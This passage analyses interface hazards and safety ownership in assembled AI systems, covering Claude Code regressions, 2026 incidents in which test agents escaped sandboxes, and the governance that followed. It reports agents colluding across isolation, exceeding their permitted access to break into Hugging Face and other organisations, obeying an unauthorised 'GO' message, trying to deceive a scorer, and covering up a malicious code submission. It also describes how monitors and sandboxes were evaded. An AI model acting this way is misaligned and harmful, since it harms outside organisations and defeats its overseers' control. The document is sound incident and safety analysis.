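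| New code for choosing the next word (25 or 26 August) | A hidden bug in the compiler for Google's chips | The bug came and went with unrelated conditions | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Lower default reasoning effort (4 March) | Users who wanted higher quality | Internal tests showed only slightly worse results | 34 days |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's pause (26 March) | Memory management, the programming interface and the model's reasoning feature | It affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it | 15 days |
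| An instruction to write less (16 April) | Other changes to the same prompt | The chosen tests showed no decline | 4 days |

The compiler bug shows how one repair can expose another fault. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different words highest. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a faulty shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut was a component failure, but its effects depended on code another team had written for a different purpose.

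The March 2026 bug that deleted old reasoning resembles the ARC-AGI-3 problem. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after a long pause, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. The model therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The change that introduced the bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests and end-to-end tests.

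Anthropic later gave two models the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving its automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. Minuteman's fault tree analysts had also needed to see more of the surrounding system.

Only some of the six faults were interface hazards in the strict sense. The lower reasoning effort was a decision that Anthropic later regretted, and the code with the deletion bug didn't work as designed. The length limit is a better example because it was an ordinary request for brevity that made the model worse at coding when combined with other prompt changes. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. These are also faults that a company chose to describe, so they don't show how common such problems are.

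### When fixing faults after release is enough

A software company can release a change to a few users first, watch the results, and withdraw a bad change within hours, whereas the Air Force could not restore a silo. Fly-fix-fly was an expensive way to develop missiles, but it suits a lot of software. On this view, preventing a few weeks of mediocre answers does not require an elaborate hazard analysis.

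The argument works well for most of what Anthropic's users lost. A customer who received a poor answer could ask again, and the company reset usage limits to compensate subscribers. But Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals warned of dangerously degraded code. Withdrawing the change restores the assistant but does not repair faulty code already in use.

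Anthropic took longer to find the faults than to reverse them. It began investigating complaints in early March 2026, and took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletion bug. In 2025 its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The company relied heavily on users to notice problems.

Users who would notice that an assistant is forgetful may still miss a theft. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that installs a software package with a hidden script that sends the user's passwords to an attacker. The agent's log shows only a successful installation. Nobody would complain, so the developer would have no reason to look for a fault.

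Scale matters as well. Suppose that a service handles a million requests a day and that a fault affects 0.8 per cent of them for 30 days, roughly the initial rate and duration of the 2025 routing error. The number of affected requests is

1,000,000 × 0.008 × 30 = 240,000

If one in 10,000 of these causes a loss that nobody can undo, there will be 24 such losses before the fix arrives.

Repair after release is therefore sufficient when people notice the harm quickly and can reverse or compensate for it. It is not sufficient for published secrets or money sent to a thief. Li and colleagues reflect this distinction in their scoring. An agent that does nothing on a safety task scores zero, and one that takes an irreversible harmful action scores below zero. Feng and colleagues mention an agent on the programming service Replit that deleted data from a live database during a development task.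 Recovering from such a loss takes some time if there is a recent backup, but without one the loss may be permanent. Engineers can make later repair more effective by keeping backups, delaying outgoing payments or requiring approval for deletions, but they first have to work out which actions the combined system can take.

The objection also wrongly assumes that nothing serious happens before release. In 2026, agents broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them.

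## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In response to the news, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, caught agents targeting real people during one of its tests.

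All of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards used in released products. In such a test, an agent attacks a program or a simulated network, often to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The safety of the test depends on the sandbox, the services connected to it, the instructions and the model, each of which may come from a different team or company.

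### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task is to exploit a specified flaw in a program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, with help from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

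The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July. By 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had run commands on 41 of the platform's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They also used an account and a computing environment that belonged to customers of two other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

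About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

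times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read in the ExploitGym paper that the scorer also checks how an agent obtained its flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

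OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents had both motives. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found 97 interested in the scorer and 89 interested in existing solutions.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they could examine. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

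### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for almost two months.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert that responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
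| 5 July | An outage, and signs that someone had gained administrator access to a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service and closed the known routes; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The early July repair followed the fly-fix-fly pattern. Engineers removed the causes they had found, but within two days agents had reached the internet again by another route. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about the break-in.

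The May observation resembles the leg test on Mars Polar Lander, because somebody had the essential fact and somebody else made the decision.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs, the earliest from April, had led to break-ins at three organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests and helps to run them.

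| Model | Consequences | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs, one organisation) | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to go further | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
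| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but access was in fact available. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website's domain. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

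The newest model behaved best, but each model faced a different scenario. Anthropic itself warns against treating three incidents as a controlled comparison.

### What each party assumed about isolation

| Party | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI expected agents without direct internet access to stay isolated | Anthropic believed that its models had no internet access, and told them so |
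| Evaluator | OpenAI again, using a benchmark whose creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible | Anthropic, with scenarios from Irregular |
| Sandbox host | OpenAI, with a software package service made by JFrog | Irregular, whose test machines had live internet access |
| Outside target | Hugging Face, which presumably expected people with valid credentials to be its users | Three organisations, one of which apparently ran a scanner that treated public software packages as safe to install |

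OpenAI had provided the package service partly as a protection, so that agents could fetch software without contacting the public internet themselves. But the service had its own internet connection, and Wijk and colleagues understood that its makers had not designed it to hide one user's activity from another. The first messages between agents, in May, required no software flaw. That part of the incident fits the definition of an interface hazard well, because the service was working as designed while OpenAI relied on it for a kind of separation it did not provide.

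Reaching the internet was different because the agents used previously unknown flaws in the service. These were component failures, which JFrog could fix in its own product.

Anthropic's account is less clear about the role of its contractor, Irregular. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but also calls it a misconfiguration that neither knew about. If Irregular left the connection open because it thought Anthropic wanted it open, the companies' assumptions conflicted, much as Marconi's and the German team's did on the Europa rocket. If somebody at Irregular chose the wrong setting, the fault began at Irregular, and Anthropic failed to check for it. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every internet path beforehand would have helped.

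None of the outside targets knew a test was taking place. An interface control document between OpenAI and JFrog, or between Anthropic and Irregular, would not have mentioned them. As with the connector on Ranger 6, someone would have had to ask what else could cross the boundary.

### The Institute's 122 runs

In AISI's tests, by contrast, nobody misunderstood the internet connection. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the Institute deliberately gave agents access so they could download tools, and deliberately disabled the developers' filters against hacking. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped the tests within about an hour.

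AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent broke out of its sandbox.

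| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 seems more prone to problem runs than Sol. If the two models were equally prone to them and the runs were independent, the chance that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of their ten problem runs would be about 2 per cent. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left online, so that figure overstates the evidence for a difference.

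In some runs, an error in AISI's task prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the intended limits. AISI thinks this encouraged the behaviour but does not fully explain it, since some agents acted the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed.

It is also unclear when the agents recognised that the people they were contacting were real. The connection was deliberately left open, so it cannot explain what happened here as it can explain Anthropic's incidents. The remaining explanations are the agents' conduct, the difficulty of the task and the incomplete instructions.

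### Reading the incidents as interface hazards

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had false information about their environment, and their instructions didn't limit where they could look for the flag. They followed those instructions, much as Mars Polar Lander's software met its incomplete specification.

OpenAI also has evidence that the software and instructions around a model affect its behavior. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used its product scaffold and standing instructions. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. OpenAI ran both tests itself after the incident, and its technical report describes the results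 as preliminary. They are still consistent with the finding that the same model can behave very differently in two scaffolds.

AISI's runs also had an interface problem, this one between organisations. The Institute had not told agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. It relied on the developers' training to prevent this deception, which the training did not reliably do.

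On this reading, the remedy is mostly ordinary engineering. The evaluator and host should agree in writing on network access and test it from inside the sandbox before each run. Someone should also remove impossible tasks, state which systems are out of bounds, and check what every shared service can reach. If this reading is right, the same models should cause little trouble after these changes. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude from going online.

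### Reading them as faults in the model

The ExploitGym instructions required each agent to use only the named flaw, but many agents spent days trying to get around that rule. If the instructions count as a specification, those agents failed to meet it.

Many of the agents also recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection because the agent followed an instruction from a source with no authority to give one. Before the attack, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. Others read the same messages and refused, so the circumstances did not make joining unavoidable.

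Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out what it could do. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The absence of malice is somewhat reassuring, but it does not make the agent safe to connect to other people's systems.

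If the model is at fault, closing one boundary will only delay the next incident, and similar behaviour should appear where access is permitted. The failed repair of early July and AISI's runs fit these predictions. The remedy would then be to train models to stop when a task is impossible and to reject instructions from unauthorised sources, and to withhold tools from models that do not.

OpenAI's account of how its research model acquired these habits partly combines the two readings. Some training tasks could not be completed as intended because a file, a tool or internet access was missing. Agents that probed their surroundings and found an unintended solution sometimes received a reward, which made such probing more likely. OpenAI measured a rise in this behaviour during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. A mismatch between a task and its sandbox thus helped produce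 a lasting tendency in the model that engineers could not remove later by correcting the mismatch.

Anthropic's incidents are best described as interface hazards at first, and also as a model fault once Opus 4.7 continued against a target it had identified as real. The model's conduct explains more of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents had a clear rule and kept working against it. AISI's case most strongly supports an explanation based on the model's behaviour, although it includes only nine runs of one model.

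### A part that searches for gaps

An AI agent that cannot finish its task may try one route after another until it finds an unusual combination of events that exposes a gap between a system's parts. In a missile, such a combination occurs only by chance, as did the timing that shut down Mercury-Redstone 1's engine, and it may never occur during the machine's working life.

Large numbers make this more likely. Suppose that a gap is so obscure that only one agent in 10,000 would find it. If 20,000 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

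1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found working credentials for the platform on 10 July and posted them where all the other agents could use them. Even a hundredfold drop in the agents' tendency to attack might therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack, because a drop applied evenly to the 700 attackers would still have left about seven.

Ability matters as well as numbers, because the same boundary can be adequate for one generation of models and inadequate for the next. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

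A hazard analysis for a test of hacking agents therefore has to treat the agent as a possible intruder as well as a component, whereas the Minuteman analysts could assume correct connection and operation. Analysts still have to work out what connects to what, because the agents could only exploit connections that people had left in place.

### Corrective measures

By the end of August all three organisations had announced changes. The two developers plan to change both the test environment and the model, which suggests that neither relies on a single explanation.

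| Organisation | Test environment and supervision | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two separate layers of network isolation; monitoring of models' written reasoning during tests; clearer rules on who can stop a run | Training that rewards agents for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Anthropic | Wider monitoring of test transcripts; stricter checks on outside evaluators | More training on the kind of conduct that Mythos 5 showed |
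| AISI | Internet access only where testers can justify it; monitoring during each run; checks that tasks have an intended solution | Further investigation with Anthropic and OpenAI |

OpenAI also removed the package service from the environment where the agents ran. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, and it later paused one kind of training for models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted training.

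One of OpenAI's new rules addresses the delay in June, when the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Now, when the monitoring system raises a severe alert, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so an incident of a different kind would be a better test. The monitor also depends on models writing down what they intend to do. These agents usually did, and they often tried to disguise their actions from the automated scorer without hiding their reasoning.

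Stronger isolation makes the tests less realistic. AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and an agent in a closed environment may show less ability than it would outside. The Institute now wants to allow only selected connections, which keeps some of the realism but requires testers to predict what an agent will need.

Outside investigators could help establish how far each explanation applies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Wijk and colleagues could do neither for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Their remit did not cover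 how its behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI had locked the model away after the incident, so they could not test how it would have behaved with a solvable task or a clearer instruction.

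## Who answers for the safety of a whole AI system

After the incidents of 2026, AI developers isolated their test environments more strictly and gave staff clearer authority to stop a run. By December OpenAI had something close to a system-level safety function for its own research. When one company assembles a product from other companies' parts, almost nobody is yet responsible for the safety of the whole system.

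### Five tests from the missile programmes

The Minuteman contracts and the military standards that followed suggest five tests.

| Test | How Minuteman met it |
|---|---|
| A named owner | Boeing had to prepare the analysis of the complete weapon system |
| Duties binding on suppliers | Each company had to analyse its own equipment and send Boeing the results |
| Analysis before operation | Boeing delivered updated analyses every quarter during development |
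| Explicit analysis of interfaces | Boeing had to check that the companies' fault trees were compatible |
| Authority to stop | The Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division decided on changes |

Even the Minuteman program did not give all of this to one organization, since Boeing could find a hazard but could not order another company to remove it. So an AI developer doesn't fail the tests merely because its executives make the final decision. But someone must have the job of examining the whole system and be able to reach a person who can halt the work.

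### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe in a sealed sandbox does not carry over to the same model with access to a company's email.

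On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before a developer continues any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety of training runs. The training team writes the safety case. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any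 incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run. The company was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

This gives each training run a named owner. It is harder to tell who is responsible for risks across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it and said that the research leads for each risk all report to its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If so, one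 person oversees the separate specialisms, but that person may not analyse how the risks they cover interact.

OpenAI also appears to pass the test of analysis before operation, at least for research. In November it introduced Control Room, a central service that decides whether each research job may continue to use a model. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

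Control Room can stop a job from getting further output from a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Reaching that decision may take much longer. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, which starts the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. The longest delay consistent with these targets is

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 1 hour

An automated monitor can now trigger a stop itself, which should usually be faster. But cutting off the model does not undo what it has already done, and a program it started elsewhere may keep running.

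OpenAI has used its authority to stop work on its own models. It suspended training of its most capable models after an agent reached an outside chatbot in September, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users about its actions and gone beyond what they had authorised. The post also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as a normal one about a model that would not have served users well, so the cancellation is weaker evidence that safety staff can overrule commercial interests.

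The interface test gives a mixed result. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes a guideline to look for weaknesses by attacking every service that a model could touch during training, such as an internet cache. In July that would have included the software package service through which agents reached the internet. The guideline searches across boundaries but places no duty on the supplier, so OpenAI would learn only what its own attacks revealed. Boeing, by contrast, received failure data from the companies that had built the equipment.

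The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning and exclude deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a wider process in which the company reviews safety before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. At each stage, the company considers whether its protections are together enough for what the model can do and access. These reviews cover OpenAI's own coding product, Codex, but a product that another firm builds on the same model has no equivalent review.

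### Anthropic's policy and the outside evaluators

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned improvements to safeguards, and on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models together with the protections around them. Since 2023 the policy has also provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is accountable for it.

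The authority to stop weakened when Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now continue if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. It can still choose to wait, and later in 2026 it delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. A Risk Report covers Anthropic's models and how Anthropic runs them. It does not require tool suppliers to analyse anything, and it cannot cover each customer's combination of tools.

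In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
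- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four projects will cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi agrees, but still considers the projects worthwhile.

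Even with full access, outside evaluators would fail the tests for ownership and authority to stop, because they advise and publish. They could provide the independent review that Minuteman lacked when Boeing checked its own equipment along with everyone else's. Apollo Research can publish a finding that OpenAI dislikes, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. So far, the evaluators' work covers models, training and internal use, but not outside products.

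### What European and Illinois law require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, can serve many uses. Its provider must document it and give the firms that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet these duties, applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

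The duties for AI systems are closer to the missile standards, but the demanding ones apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide on credit. The provider of a high-risk system is the firm that puts it on the market under its own name, even if every part came from elsewhere. Such a system would meet all five tests, at least on paper:

| Test | AI Act's rule for high-risk systems |
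|---|---|
| A named owner | The provider |
| Duties binding on suppliers | Written agreements on information, technical access and help |
| Analysis before operation | Risk management and an assessment of conformity before sale |
| Explicit analysis of interfaces | Documents that show how components feed into one another and how the system interacts with outside software |
| Authority to stop | People who can interrupt the system; withdrawal or recall by the provider |

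The supplier agreements come from Article 25, on responsibilities along the value chain. They are weaker than Minuteman's contracts because a supplier must help the provider but doesn't have to carry out its own hazard analysis. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. Many of the servers that connect assistants to outside services are free and open source.

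Article 25 also covers firms that change how an existing system is used. If an employer takes a general office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must then cooperate with the employer, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

These rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so European law currently regulates these models more fully than the systems that contain them.

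Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of large AI developers. An audit can reveal whether a developer keeps its promises, but it does not put the auditor in charge of any system. The audits also cover only large developers, so a small company could combine a large developer's model with other firms' software without being audited.

### One product, three suppliers

Suppose a firm sells an assistant that reads job applications, ranks them and emails the candidates. It rents a model from one company, uses a second company's scaffold and connects a third company's email tool. Each supplier may have tested its own part. But the model's developer does not know that the model will read a candidate's covering letter alongside other people's applications, and the email tool's maker is unaware that a model will write the messages.

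From December 2027, the firm selling this assistant in the EU will have to analyse its three parts in combination. If the firm uses the same parts to build an assistant that manages its customers' calendars, like the one that revealed a medical appointment, the system will probably not be high-risk, and the Act will not require that analysis.

Developers' policies don't fill this gap. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for such cases, explicitly excludes firms that build products on a frontier system from its definition of a developer. That is reasonable for a paper about the dangers of powerful models, but the assembled product then needs a safety case from somebody else.

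The firm that chooses the parts is the obvious candidate to answer for the safety of the whole system, because only that firm knows what the parts are for and which other parts they will be used with. When users choose the tools, the scaffold's developer is usually in the best position to take responsibility, because every tool call passes through its software, which can restrict or block the call. The scaffold's developer will need help from the model's developer on how the model handles hostile text, and from the tool's supplier on what the tool does with data.

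### A safety tool that analysed itself

Published hazard analyses of assembled AI systems are rare. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied their own tool, which uses language models to draft STPA analyses. The tool calls models from several companies through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. The tool's own software lists the commands to consider, checks the results, compares different models' answers and blocks the release of a report that contains errors. An engineer can override the block by giving a written reason.

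The researchers applied STPA to the tool itself, an analysis they call meta-STPA. They treated the model, the checking software, the comparison of answers, the release gate and the engineer as controllers, and worked through the four types of unsafe command. Most of the hazards they found were outside the model.

| Hazard | Protection |
|---|---|
| A call to a model leaves no record | The tool logs every call |
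| A model's version changes unnoticed between runs | The tool records the model and version |
| The tool's written rules change between runs | The tool records a digital fingerprint of the rules |
| Two models' matching findings look different because they use different names | The tool compares wording instead of identifiers |
| Someone emails a report with unresolved errors | The tool blocks it or records the override |
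| A tampered description of a system steers the analysis | The tool treats the description as data and ignores instructions in it |

The naming problem occurred in practice when two models gave the same controllers different names and the software that compared identifiers reported complete disagreement. This is a clear example of an interface hazard because each model's names were acceptable on their own and the comparison worked as written.

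To check their results, Tetteh and colleagues had models repeat the analysis from a description of the tool. A program then searched their output for eight safety principles that the researchers had derived from the hazards. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced all eight, while a weaker pair produced three. The stronger pair also produced all eight for a second tool, an assistant that reviews software changes. A weaker pair given the full set of rules produced none for an automatic brake, a medical pump or a drone's landing controller.

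The perfect scores are less impressive because the models' instructions already contained the eight principles, several of which told the model to raise a particular hazard. A better test is the run without the principles, in which the weaker pair of models produced six of the eight. That pair averaged 4.7 over three runs. An ordinary STPA can therefore cover more than half of these concerns without specific instructions. The count is rough because the search program matched word patterns, and longer texts tended to contain more matches.

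The researchers also tried 20 requests designed to make the tool misbehave, such as by inventing a safety standard. The average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.03 to 1.85 when the tool received 21 rules on how to write an analysis. Adding the eight principles from the meta-STPA made no measurable difference. The researchers had expected this, because a single request does not test record-keeping or the release gate. The experiment therefore did not test whether the protections against hazards outside the model prevent harm.

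No practising safety engineer scored the analyses, and the researchers consider such scoring the most important check still missing. The same researchers built the tool, derived the principles and wrote the program that looked for those principles. The study shows that STPA can direct attention to the software around a model, but it does not show that STPA finds most of the hazards there.

### Cost, change and open ecosystems

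The simplest argument against a central safety function is that it takes resources and time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter test environments also took substantial engineering work and delayed research. A small firm has fewer people to do such work, and a developer that takes more care than its rivals may fall behind them.

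Drafting an analysis has become cheap, but someone still has to read it. Tetteh and colleagues spent only tens of dollars on model calls for all their experiments. For the same tool, GPT-4o listed 48 unsafe commands and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 248. If an engineer spent five minutes on each command, the shorter list would take 4 hours and the longer one almost 21, and the engineer still wouldn't know how much either list had missed.

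The reply to the cost argument is to match the amount of analysis to the danger. An assistant that can only read public web pages needs little analysis, while one that can send money or private data needs much more. This reduces the burden but does not remove the competitive problem, which common rules could ease.

A second difficulty is that AI products change too quickly for a missile-style analysis. If a product's five suppliers each change their part once a month, the firm faces 60 changes a year. Some hazards also appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI employees encountered while using a long-running model, and that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and restored limited access. It concluded that gradual deployment,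 which is fly-fix-fly with a small first group of users, is valuable.

Even with gradual deployment, somebody has to decide beforehand what the new model will be allowed to access. Analysts can also attach safeguards to the parts of the system that change least. OpenAI put Control Room's stopping mechanism in the software that runs its models because research jobs are scattered across teams and change frequently. The firm in the example could enforce limits on outgoing email in its scaffold and repeat the analysis only when a change affects those limits. To do that, it must know when a supplier has changed something, so it needs to record the model's version.

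Responsibility for the whole system is hardest to assign in open ecosystems. The Air Force could name an integrating contractor because it was paying all seven companies. No single organisation pays or appoints everyone who writes free tools for AI assistants, and a volunteer who publishes a calendar tool can't foresee every combination of tools it will be used with. Requiring each volunteer to analyse the whole system would mostly stop them from publishing.

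A duty on the company that sells or operates the scaffold would avoid much of this, since that company can limit what the tools do without controlling the people who write them. It works less well when a private user runs a free scaffold with tools from strangers. The user is then the integrator and usually lacks the knowledge to do the job. Safe default settings would help, but a user can switch them off, and the people harmed may be outsiders who never chose the risk.

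### Proposals at the end of 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Whenever a model was about to cross an agreed threshold, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

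The proposed thresholds would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not measure the effect of the scaffold, which greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Unless the other evaluations cover scaffolds and tools, a company could make a system much more capable without crossing the threshold that triggers a safety review.
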